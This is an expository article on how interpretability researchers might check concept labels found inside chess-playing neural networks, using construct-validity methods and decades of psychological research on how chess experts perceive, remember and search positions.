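# Using research on human experts to check concepts found inside AI models

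## What does it mean to find a concept inside a model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions of numbers that govern a network's behaviour, so nobody can look up what a given part is for. Researchers often describe a part by naming a concept. For example, they may say that part of a chess network tracks king safety, or that part of a medical network responds to pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how human experts in the same fields see and sort their material. Their results could be used to test interpretability researchers' claims, once it is clear what those claims mean.

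### Layers, activations and features

A network works in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the one before and computes a new list. These numbers are the network's activations for that input. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has 20 layers in its main body. Each layer produces 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*). The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

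McGrath and colleagues use "concept" to mean any function that assigns a number to a chess position. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while a score for how freely the pieces can move gives a range of values. The concepts they test include two common tactics, the fork and the pin. In a fork, one piece attacks two or more enemy pieces at once. A pin holds a piece in place because moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it. An attack on the king is called a check, and the player must answer it immediately. The Elo rating, the standard scale of chess skill, estimates a player's strength from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three points in every four games.

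A feature is a unit in the activations, or a direction (a weighted sum of many activations), that responds to some property of the input. Researchers look for directions because single units are often hard to interpret. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap, so one unit may respond to several unrelated things. This is called superposition, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys it.

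Researchers look for a concept chosen in advance by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the concept from the model's activations. McGrath and colleagues trained probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on other positions. To check that the probes' accuracy came from the network's own computation, they also trained one probe on the raw board input and one to predict random numbers.

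A sparse autoencoder starts without any concept. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few features out of many:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* measures how active that feature is on the current input, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both approximation error and total activity, which pushes most of the *f* values to zero. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) rewrote the 512 activations of a small chess model this way, with 4,096 or 8,192 features. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input, so it describes a computation instead of a state. Neither tool names the features, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate each one and write a label.

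Saliency maps and causal interventions link a network's input or inner workings to its output. A saliency map shows which parts of the input a method credits for the output, such as the pieces behind a chosen chess move. Such maps need to be read with caution. McGrath and colleagues cite an experiment in which maps from a trained and an untrained network could not be told apart by eye. In a causal intervention, the researcher changes or removes part of the activations, lets the network finish its computation and measures how the output changes. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) subtract one feature's contribution inside the chess network Leela Chess Zero and record how much the probability of a given move changes.

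### How a label goes wrong

Suppose a researcher collects the twenty positions that activate some feature most strongly. In all twenty a knight attacks the king and queen together, so she labels the feature "knight fork". In fact the feature responds to any check by a knight, and slightly more strongly when the knight also hits a queen. She now takes 10,000 fresh positions and finds the feature active in 400 of them. (All the numbers are invented.)

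Precision and recall measure how well a label fits a feature. Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that match the label. Recall is the share of all positions matching the label where the feature is active.

| Label | Matching positions | Of these, feature active in | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight fork | 250 | 100 | 100/400 = 25% | 100/250 = 40% |
| Knight check | 480 | 384 | 384/400 = 96% | 384/480 = 80% |

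The F1 score, a kind of average that is high only when precision and recall are both high, is 0.31 for "knight fork" and 0.87 for "knight check". The wrong label, "knight fork", would still easily pass a test for mere association, because forks make up 2.5% of all positions but 25% of those that activate the feature. Only positions that fit one label but not the other can show which is right. Of the 250 forks, 125 do not attack the king, and the feature is active in none of those. Of the 480 checks, 355 involve no fork, and the feature is active in 284 of them, the same 80% as for checks in general.

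Such mistakes occur in practice. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a language-model feature with the published label "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A label can also be accurate but too coarse. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that a human expert had labelled and found only 235 distinct labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, although the annotator's notes tied some of these to algebra or scientific writing.

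It is harder to say how often labels fail. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 feature descriptions that an automatic judge had scored zero, and traced 43.5% of the errors to poor original labels. Because the sample included only descriptions that had scored zero, this figure is not an error rate for labels in general.

In chess, a program can check many labels on thousands of boards. Lin and colleagues wrote rules to do this for a selection of Leela's features. A feature labelled as detecting an enemy knight reached 100% precision and recall. Another, labelled as detecting checks that force the loss of a rook or queen, reached 71.5% precision but only 11.6% recall. They attribute the low recall to rules that are broader than the features, with several features splitting one tactic between them. That is plausible, but a label that was too general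 could also produce low recall.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Even when a label is correct, the researcher could be making any of several claims about the network, each of which needs its own evidence. "The model has the concept of a fork" might mean that information about forks is present in the activations, that one feature stores it, that the model uses it to choose moves, or that the model uses it as people do.

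A probe gives evidence about whether information is present in a model's activations. The board already contains all the information about forks, and the layers can only rearrange it, so the useful finding is that a simple probe reads the concept more accurately from the activations than from the raw input. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues describe two features, each either 0 or 1, that share a single activation equal to the first minus the second. The best linear probe recovers half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A probe that also sets negative values to zero recovers 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that a feature is on. When *p* is 5%, that is about 95%, so a researcher with only a linear probe would badly underestimate how much information the activation carries.

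Information in a model may not be stored in a single feature. Karvonen and colleagues took simple facts about a chess position, such as "there is a knight on f3", and found the sparse-autoencoder feature that classified each one best. These features had an average F1 score of 0.48, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. Combining all the high-precision features to rebuild the board raised the score to 0.85, so much of the missing information was present but spread over several features. A linear probe also reads along one direction, but the researcher fits that direction using the correct answers, and the network doesn't necessarily use it as a unit. The autoencoder may also have lowered the single-feature score, since it can split one of the network's features into several.

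Neither result shows whether the model uses the concept. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that in medical and other networks, a probe can recover a concept from a layer "without the model ever relying on it". Only an intervention tests reliance, and its results support narrower claims than they often seem to. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often it refuses, the researcher can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of request.

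Chess adds another difficulty, because changing one concept in a position can change others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its own king, where moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network in a state that no real position would produce, and its output may then mean little.

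The claim that a model uses a concept as people do is stronger than the claims above. A network might detect forks and depend on them but still work them out square by square, whereas a strong player recognises a familiar group of pieces at once. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. The highest level requires an account that predicts what the network will do under changes the account was not fitted to, but even this doesn't establish that people use the concept in the same way. To show that a network's use of forks is human-like, researchers also have to measure people and test whether players and the network find the same positions hard, make the same errors or treat the same positions as alike. Joshi and colleagues warn against skipping this step and projecting human concepts onto "alien" structure.

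### Construct validity

A written rule can determine whether a chess position contains a fork, but not whether a king is safe. McGrath and colleagues took their scores for concepts like king safety from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. They concede that this choice is arbitrary, because another engine, another version of Stockfish, or any given grandmaster would score positions differently. Without an agreed standard to compare a feature against, precision and recall have no firm basis.

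Psychologists faced the same problem with tests for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed judging a test by a whole pattern of predictions. It called the trait a construct, and used the term construct validity for the question of whether the test measures that trait. In the paper's invented example, scores on "test X" correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. In further studies, X correlates at 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and psychiatric patients with anxiety score highest of four diagnosed groups. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational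 aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

This gives three tests. A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), differ from measures of different things (discriminant validity), and separate groups known to differ. As an example of the third test, Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes to the church that churchgoers and non-churchgoers answered differently, as expected. They add that a perfect split would have been suspicious, because some people who don't attend church think well of it.

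Agreement between measurements is stronger evidence when the methods differ. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, show why with data from the 1930s on schoolchildren's characters. Classmates' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings mostly reflected something about being rated by classmates, which a researcher using only that method would have mistaken for character.

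*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) applies discriminant validity to probes. Let *T* be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if not, and let *N* be the same for the food. One probe outputs *T* and another outputs *T* + 0.5*N*. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest, so both probes rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, and both earn a perfect score. But only the second probe's output also depends on whether the review praises the food.

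Klein then trained many real probes on reviews in which the verdicts on food and service agreed nine times in ten. In one language model, rewriting only the verdict on the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service, depending on the probe. These probes were all statistically as accurate as the best one. Training on reviews in which the two verdicts were uncorrelated removed much of the effect. The knight feature has the same weakness. Forks and checks often occur together, so only positions with one but not the other can show which the feature follows.

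### Why experts, and why independence matters

Research on experts can supply all three of Cronbach and Meehl's tests. If a feature tracks king safety in chess, its activity should agree with strong players' judgements of it and not merely follow who has more pieces. Elo ratings sort players into groups known to differ in skill, so a researcher can test whether networks trained to play at different strengths differ in the ways that players do. In medicine, eye trackers record where radiologists look, and specialists can say which cases seem similar.

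Such data are valuable because they provide an external check, which is evidence about a claimed concept that nobody used to find or label that concept. Much routine testing of labels does not provide this. Lin and colleagues asked three chess players, rated from above 1000 to above 2100 Elo, to score how consistent each feature's active squares looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 out of 5, against 2.05 for the network's ordinary units. That is good evidence that the transcoder finds more consistent patterns, but the players were judging the same sort of display that labellers work from. If shown the knight feature's strongest positions, they would have seen twenty forks and given it the highest score.

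A labelling procedure can partly separate writing a description from testing it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models wrote descriptions of features from one set of articles and tested each other's descriptions on another. The tests included harder negative examples, in which the feature was inactive but a similar one was active. This procedure guards against descriptions that fit only the examples they came from. It is less effective against habits that both models share because they learned from much the same human writing.

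Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, ranging from two nearly identical methods to two that differ as much as possible. Recordings of how chess players or radiologists behave, made without reference to any network, fall well towards the independent end of that range. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two supposed measures of one construct disagree, the fault may lie in either measure or in the idea of the construct. If a "king safety" feature fails to match the experts, the label may be wrong, the network may have a related concept that players lack, or the psychologists may have measured the players badly.

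## How do chess experts see a position?

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. According to the review *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), he found no difference between stronger and weaker players in how far ahead they looked or how many positions they examined. The strongest players spent their time on better moves, and often saw a reasonable one within seconds.

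De Groot then tested his players' memory. He showed them unfamiliar positions from master games for 2 to 15 seconds each and asked them to rebuild each position on another board. A grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player, a strong amateur of roughly 1800 to 2000 Elo, barely reached 50%. De Groot concluded that masters take in a position as large groups of pieces, sometimes including important empty squares.

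### Timing the pauses

De Groot had no objective way to tell where one group of pieces ended and the next began. Chase and Simon (1973) found one in *Perception in Chess*, using only three players: a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They called each group a chunk, meaning a familiar set of pieces that a player stores and recognises as one unit.

In Chase and Simon's recall task, a player looked at a board for 5 seconds and rebuilt it from memory, then looked again and started over until the copy was perfect. In their copying task, the player could look back at the original as often as necessary. The boards included middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, endgames with 12 to 15, and scrambled boards, which they made by moving the pieces of real positions to random squares.

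After one look at a real middle-game position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On scrambled boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore depended on seeing arrangements that occur in chess, not on having a better memory in general.

Sixteen pieces was still well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's masters had managed. Chase and Simon suspected that the difference came from their choice of positions, some of which were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. They tried nine new ones with no exchange under way, and the master's score rose from 62% to 81%, the amateur's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%. The master recognised the games behind four of the nine positions, but he scored only slightly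 higher on those (83%) than on the rest (79%).

Chase and Simon used the copying task to estimate where chunks begin and end, assuming that a player picks up one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after the same glance usually followed each other within 2 seconds. When the player looked back at the original board between two pieces, the average gap was about 3 seconds. Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause of more than 2 seconds in the recall task as a boundary between chunks.

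To check this rule, they recorded which of five relations held between each piece and the next one placed: attack, defence, standing on neighbouring squares, same colour and same type. If the rule is right, pieces placed in quick succession should share many relations, and pieces placed on either side of a long pause should share fewer, closer to the number for a random pair. The table shows two of the sixteen combinations they counted. Almost all the pairs in the last column come from pawn chains, diagonal lines in which each pawn defends the next.

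| Pairs of successive pieces | No relation | Defence, neighbours, same colour and type |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs from the same boards | 32.0% | 1.6% |
| Copying, same glance | 2.8% | 23.0% |
| Copying, new glance in between | 20.3% | 0.9% |
| Recall, pause of up to 2 seconds | 3.1% | 17.9% |
| Recall, pause of more than 2 seconds | 25.8% | 2.6% |

Across all sixteen combinations, the percentages for pairs from the same glance correlated at 0.89 with those for short pauses in recall, and at −0.04 with those for random pairs. The percentages for long pauses correlated at 0.87 with those for random pairs. Two quite different tasks therefore put the borders in similar places, which is the kind of agreement between methods that Campbell and Fiske asked for.

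Most of the master's chunks were ordinary patterns. Of the 77 chunks he recalled across 14 positions, 60 were pawn chains, castled kings with their defenders, or clusters of pieces of one colour. His first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner.

The master recalled more chunks than the other players, contrary to prediction. He averaged 7.7 chunks per middle-game position, while the amateur averaged 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. If everybody's short-term memory holds about the same number of chunks, he should have recalled larger chunks but no more of them. Chase and Simon thought that he might have linked chunks into bigger structures, or might have worked out some pieces from his knowledge of similar games. De Groot had calculated that a player could score more than 44% by guessing, just by setting up the most typical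 position from master games.

It is also unclear how much the relations within chunks have to do with chess, since these relations followed nearly the same pattern in the master, the amateur and the beginner. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. They counted a group of pieces as a chunk if the person recalled them together on two attempts, with no other piece in between, and did not use timing.

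On real positions, the players' largest chunks averaged 4.56 pieces and the non-players' averaged 2.60. But pieces within a chunk shared about as many relations for non-players as for players. Only attack and defence relations were more common among the players, averaging 0.47 between successive pieces compared with 0.23 for the non-players. People who don't know the rules also group neighbouring pieces of the same colour and type, so finding such groups in somebody's recall, or in a network, is poor evidence of chess knowledge. Among the rated players, the size of the largest chunk correlated with rating at 0.60, while the number of attack and defence relations did not reliably correlate with rating.

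### From chunks to templates

Chase and Simon's explanation became known as chunking theory. In this theory, a player looking at a board runs through a series of quick tests, such as whether there is a pawn on a certain square, and each answer leads to another test. Gobet gives the assumed time for one test as 10 milliseconds. The series ends at a stored chunk, and the player keeps only a label for it in short-term memory, which has room for about seven labels. The chunk can also bring a plausible move to mind, which would explain how masters find good moves without examining more positions than weaker players do. Learning a new chunk takes about 8 seconds. Simon and Gilmartin wrote a program based on this theory that recalled positions better than strong amateurs but worse than masters, and from its results they estimated that a grandmaster knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

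Distraction barely weakens a player's memory of a chess position seen for 5 seconds. Charness (1976) made players wait 30 seconds before recalling a board and gave some of them another task in the meantime. Their scores fell by only 6% to 8%, and even finding the best move in a different position had little effect. If the players had only labels in short-term memory, the distraction should have erased the position, so they seem to retain something else as well.

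Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, showed players up to five boards in a row, for 5 seconds each, before asking them to recall any of the positions. The percentage of pieces recalled fell with each extra board, but strong players still recalled more pieces than the original theory allows. One master trained himself to attempt up to nine boards and placed as many as 160 pieces correctly.

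With the 2-second rule, Gobet and Simon found chunks of up to 15 pieces. A defender of the original theory could cite this to argue that masters' chunks are so large that one label per board is enough. But a large group of pieces rarely recurs exactly, so a player would need to learn an enormous number of chunks, one for every small variation.

Gobet and Simon proposed templates instead. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and slots that the player can fill quickly with variable details. The King's Indian Defence, a common opening, can serve as an illustration. In one of its main lines the pawns in the centre block each other, and many games reach positions that differ only in where a few pieces stand. (Letters name the columns of the board and numbers the rows. The split below is invented for illustration.)

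| Part of the template | Contents |
|---|---|
| Core: White | King g1; pawns c4, d5, e4, g2, h2 |
| Core: Black | King g8; bishop g7; pawns c7, d6, e5, g6, h7 |
| Slot: White's king's knight | f3, e1 or d3 |
| Slot: White's dark-squared bishop | c1, d2 or e3 |
| Slot: Black's king's knight | f6, d7, e8 or h5 |
| Slot: Black's f-pawn | f7 or f5 |
| Slot: plans | White advances on the queen's side, Black on the king's side |

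The four slots for pieces allow 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 combinations. A player with only fixed chunks would need 72 large chunks to recognise each position whole. With a template, the player recognises the core's 13 pieces once and then fills in the four slots.

Gobet describes how a template develops. It starts as an ordinary chunk, which the player reaches through a series of tests. As the player studies more games of the same type, further tests accumulate below that chunk. When several branches test the same kind of thing, such as the position of a knight, that item becomes a slot. Filling a slot takes less than a second, whereas creating a new chunk takes 8 seconds, so a master can record much of an unfamiliar position in a 5-second look. The template is also linked to other knowledge, such as the name of the opening and the usual plans.

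The theory specifies times and capacities, so programmers could implement it as a program, CHREST. The program moves a simulated eye around the board, sorts what it finds through a growing network of tests, and rebuilds the position from the chunks and templates it reached. It reproduced both the several-board results and human eye movements fairly closely. According to Gong and colleagues, CHREST predicts that after a brief look at a board, stronger players will recall more pieces and their largest chunk will be bigger, but the number of chunks will hardly depend on skill. Among their own players, the size of the largest chunk rose with rating, as predicted, but on real positions the number of chunks did too.

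CHREST also predicts a small advantage for experts on scrambled boards, although Chase and Simon had found none. A scrambled board will contain a few familiar groups by chance, and a player who knows more groups will notice more of them. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, found a very small but reliable advantage, which Chase and Simon's experiment with three players had little chance of detecting. *The role of constraints in expert memory* then tested 36 players on boards scrambled in several ways. The results fitted template theory better than a rival account in which experts do better only to the extent that the material keeps the regularities of real chess.

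People seem to need some experience of chess, but not much, to remember real positions better than nonsense ones. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports an experiment in which beginners rebuilt real positions more accurately than nonsense ones. In Gong and colleagues' study, non-players did not form more or larger chunks for real positions.

### Where experts look

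A player who reconstructs a position from memory may fill in some pieces by guessing. Eye tracking records an earlier stage, when the player is still looking at the position. It measures fixations (moments when the eye rests on one place) and the jumps between them. If experts take in groups of pieces at once, they should need fewer fixations than weaker players and should often look between pieces rather than at them.

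*Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (Reingold, Charness and colleagues, 2001) measured how much of the board a player can use at one fixation. Players saw two pictures of a board alternate, with a short blank between them, and had to spot the one piece that changed, which takes no knowledge of chess. A computer turned every piece into a grey blob except those inside a circular window that followed the player's gaze. The computer then adjusted the window to the smallest size that didn't slow the player down.

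Eight experts, with an average rating of 2278, could take in a far larger area of the board on real positions than eight intermediate players and 16 novices could. The experts had no such advantage on scrambled boards, which had pieces on the same squares as the real ones but with their identities exchanged. The difference therefore cannot come from better eyesight or from how crowded the boards were.

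Reingold and colleagues then showed 40 other people a three-by-three board and asked whether the king was in check. Experts answered in 0.86 seconds on average and novices in 1.21. Experts kept their eyes on the empty centre square throughout 15.9% of trials, compared with 1.6% for novices, and a larger share of the experts' fixations fell between pieces. The experts' lead did not reliably shrink in either speed or accuracy when letters replaced the familiar symbols for the pieces, although the researchers had expected it to. This makes the task weaker evidence that the advantage comes from experience of chess.

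A 2010 experiment by Bilalić, Langner and colleagues, in *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, separated knowing the pieces from knowing where they usually stand. Eight experts and 15 novices had to say whether a board held exactly four knights and bishops, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The experts took about half as long as the novices. The groups did not differ when they only had to say whether the board held 15 pieces of any kind.

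On real positions, the experts' second fixation landed much closer to a knight or bishop than their first, while the novices looked at nearly everything. Scrambling the board removed the experts' quick focus, but they still finished well ahead of the novices. Bilalić and colleagues explain this by the experts' familiarity with individual pieces, which they could identify without looking straight at them. This familiarity also helps explain why scrambling hurts experts less here than in recall, since counting pieces depends more on telling them apart than on seeing how they fit together. The eye-movement results come from only five experts and six novices, because the equipment failed for the others.

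Experts also look in useful places when choosing a move. In *The perceptual aspect of skilled performance in chess*, Charness, Reingold and colleagues gave experts and intermediate players five positions to solve. The experts were faster and more accurate, made fewer fixations and moved their eyes further between them. Fixation length is a less dependable sign of skill. De Groot and Gobet had found shorter fixations in masters, but Charness and colleagues found no difference, and neither did Reingold and colleagues in the check task.

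Sukhorukov, Gostilovich and Phan (2026), in *Effect of visual attention on the outcome of a chess game*, tested whether gaze could predict success by tracking the eyes of 30 people as they worked on 15 puzzles. Successful players tended to look at the critical areas of the board. The researchers calculated 116 measures of gaze, including measures of attention to important squares, and 73 of them were statistically significant. Their best model predicted with 89% accuracy whether a person would solve a puzzle. However, it used measures selected separately for each puzzle, with data from only 30 people per puzzle, so it may have fitted peculiarities of these puzzles that would not help with new ones.

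Chase and Simon had pointed out that all eye-movement studies are limited because a fixation shows roughly where someone looked, but not what information they took in. Two players can look at the same bishop, one because it attacks the king and the other because it is in the way.

### Squares or relations?

In chunking and template theory, a chunk includes the squares its pieces stand on. A castled king on g1 with pawns on f2, g2 and h2 is one chunk, and the same shape on the other side of the board is a different one. Critics find this too rigid because players see analogies between positions that have few pieces on the same squares, and they talk about the pieces' functions.

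Reflecting a position from left to right can test whether players store only the relations between pieces or also their locations. Reflection preserves every attack and defence but puts nearly all the pieces on unfamiliar squares. If players stored only relations, they should recall the reflected board as well as the original. Gobet and Simon found that reflection made recall worse, and Saariluoma obtained similar evidence by shifting groups of pieces to other parts of the board. Players therefore store location too, at least when they see a position briefly.

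Linhares and Brum asked players to match similar positions and found that stronger players were better at matching by abstract relations. Bilalić and Gobet replied that the players had followed their instructions and would have matched by appearance if told to. Linhares and Brum answered that novices could not match by abstract relations even when told to. Both points seem right. The experiment showed that experts can use abstract relations, but not that they do so whenever they see a board. Charness later suggested that skilled players have several kinds of representation and use whichever suits the task.

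Online games give indirect evidence that relations between pieces matter to how experts see a position. *The geometry of expertise* (Leone, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2014) compared players rated above 1900 with players rated between 1000 and 1400, using 175,000 three-minute games for each group. The weaker players more often replied with a piece within three and a half squares of the opponent's last move, and more often moved the same piece twice in a row. Leone and colleagues took this as evidence that experts link distant pieces that work together. But good strategy alone could produce the same difference, since beginners' books advise against moving one piece repeatedly.

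### Does knowledge explain more than chunks?

Holding, a psychologist who rejected chunking theory, argued that masters remember the gist of a position. In his SEEK theory (search, evaluation, knowledge), a master classifies a new position as a set of common themes, or as a typical position with some differences, without needing to recognise particular groups of pieces. In his view, masters play better because they search more, judge the resulting positions better and know more.

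Gobet mainly objects that Holding's SEEK theory is too vague to test. Holding described it in words and never specified how players access their knowledge or how long that takes. This gap is serious because masters can put back about 70% of the pieces from memory after seeing a board for one second, which leaves little time for deliberate analysis.

A similar calculation counts against one version of a theory by Ericsson and Kintsch, in which experts store each piece in a mental copy of the 64 squares. Experts would have to store 32 pieces in 5 seconds, or one about every 160 milliseconds, but the memory experts Ericsson had studied in other fields needed at least a second per item. The theory avoids this problem if experts store whole patterns on the mental board instead, but then it relies mostly on pattern recognition to explain their memory.

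The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by Lane and Chang, who argue that strategic knowledge accounts for part of experts' memory advantage. An expert may recognise a strategic feature shared by two boards that have no visible pattern in common. Template theory can explain some of this, because a template includes plans and labels as well as pieces. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because if a template's slots can hold strategic ideas, both accounts predict an effect of strategic knowledge. An expert advantage for positions that share a strategic idea but match no common template would distinguish the two accounts.

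A recent sorting experiment shows how experience shapes such knowledge, though it doesn't settle which theory is right. In *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess*, Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2026) had players judge which standard chess motifs belong together. Experts and intermediate players organised the motifs in significantly similar ways, but neither group was significantly similar to the novices. The big change may therefore come fairly early in a player's development. However, a few inconsistent novices would be enough to prevent a significant similarity, so its absence is weak evidence that the groups differ.

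### Do experts search deeper?

De Groot's influential finding that masters look no further ahead than weaker players is one reason psychologists turned to perception. But he relied on what players said aloud. His weakest players were also already good, so he would have had trouble seeing anything that improves mostly early in learning.

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, avoided both problems by leaving chess. They used a simpler game in which two players take turns to place pieces on a board of four squares by nine, and the first to get four in a row wins. They then built a model of how a person chooses a move:

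1. The model scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and giving each a weight.
2. It looks ahead by extending whichever line of play currently seems best for both sides, and drops moves that score badly.
3. It overlooks some features at random, as an inattentive person would.

The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the best line the fitted model finds. As a check, they tracked the eyes of ten players. The squares these players looked at correlated at 0.54 with the squares the model searched.

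Thirty people then played over five sessions and gained 90 Elo points on average. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Changes in the weights lowered the players' ratings by about 7 points. Planning also became deeper with practice among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones, and their weights improved too.

This is good evidence that people learning a new game come to plan further ahead, but weaker evidence about chess masters. Five sessions are far less than ten years of practice, and Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, note that the game is relatively simple. It gives players fewer patterns to learn than chess does. The depths are also estimates from a model. At 4 to 6 moves, they are higher than the depths players report, and van Opheusden and colleagues accept that the later moves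 are only loosely planned. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, describe this sort of tree search as the main framework in the field, so most rival estimates share its assumptions.

When van Opheusden and colleagues allowed more time per move, people planned further ahead but did not play better. They also overlooked more features, which seems to have cancelled the benefit, so deeper search helps only players who notice what is on the board. More than half of the improvement over the five sessions came from noticing more features, which is closer to what de Groot called perception than to what he called search.

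Supporters of chunking can accept that experts search deeply. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, a reply to Holding, argues that recognised patterns could supply mechanisms that his account of search lacks. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* adds that templates may help players store imagined positions quickly and search among types of position as well as single moves. If so, players who know more patterns should also search more effectively, and it remains unclear how much pattern knowledge and search each contribute at a given level of skill. Nobody has yet produced a breakdown for chess masters like the one for four-in-a-row.

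### What to expect from other systems that learn chess

None of these theories was written for neural networks, and some of what they explain comes from limits that a network need not have. AlphaZero receives all 64 squares at once, without eye movements or a 5-second viewing limit, so we can't infer anything about it from a human memory span of seven chunks. The parts that could apply to a network concern which positions a chess player treats as alike and what changes as the player improves.

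| Account | Positions that should count as alike | What should grow with strength |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Those with the same familiar groups on the same squares | The number and size of familiar groups |
| Templates | Those with the same core, even if details differ | The number of position types with their own slots |
| Relations | Those with the same attacks and defences, on any squares | Reliance on function over appearance |
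| Strategic knowledge | Those that call for similar plans, even with no shared pattern | The quality of judgements about a position |
| Search | No particular grouping | The length of the lines examined |

Testing only whether a system does worse on scrambled boards would prove little, because almost any system trained on real games will do worse on boards unlike those games, whether or not it has anything like chunks. Chunking theory predicts more specifically that the gap between real and scrambled boards should widen as the system gets stronger. It also predicts that stronger systems should keep a small advantage on scrambled boards where familiar groups occur by chance. Groups held together only by colour and closeness should not count as chunks, since people who have never learned the rules form those too.

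Reflecting the board from left to right separates the accounts better. If a network stores groups of pieces by square, its activations for a castled king should change substantially after the reflection. If it stores attacks and defences, much of what it computes should stay the same. The test requires a network whose design allows both outcomes. Many networks apply the same calculation at every square, which helps them recognise a shape wherever it occurs. In such a network, insensitivity to location could come from the programmers' choices rather than from anything learned about chess.

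## Do chess networks represent the concepts that players name?

Chess players have names for many of the things that matter in a position, from a pinned knight to an exposed king. The simplest way to use their expertise is to look for each named concept in a network's activations. Older chess engines make this easy because their programmers turned many of these concepts into formulas. A researcher can use a formula for mobility, for example, to label 100,000 positions without asking a grandmaster.

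### Probing AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a particularly useful network to search because it learned only from games against itself. A network trained to imitate people might track king safety simply because those people care about it. AlphaZero had no human games to imitate, so if its activations track king safety, playing well probably requires that information or something close to it. McGrath and colleagues searched the network using labels from human programmers and test positions from ChessBase, an archive of human games, but neither was used to train AlphaZero.

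They took 93 concepts from the formula that Stockfish 8 used to evaluate positions and programmed another 116 themselves. The Stockfish concepts are mostly broad scores, such as king safety, mobility and space. The others are narrower, such as whether there is a knight fork. For each concept, they fitted a probe of this form:

*ĉ* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₆₃₈₄*z*₁₆₃₈₄ + *b*

The *z* values are one layer's activations, and *ĉ* is the predicted label. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. Fitting chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the following as small as possible, where *c* is the true label:

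average of (*c* − *ĉ*)² + *λ*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*b*|)

The second term penalises large weights and makes the probe sparse by pushing most of them to zero. This stops the probe from building a complicated concept of its own, but it can also make the probe miss information in the layer. Suppose a queen can be captured, and a layer marks this with a positive activation on the queen's square. A probe needs weights on all 64 squares to use this fully, but the penalty may leave weights only on the squares where queens are captured most often. Pawn concepts account for a large share of the failures that McGrath and colleagues report. They suspect a similar problem there, because a position usually contains more pawns than any other piece.

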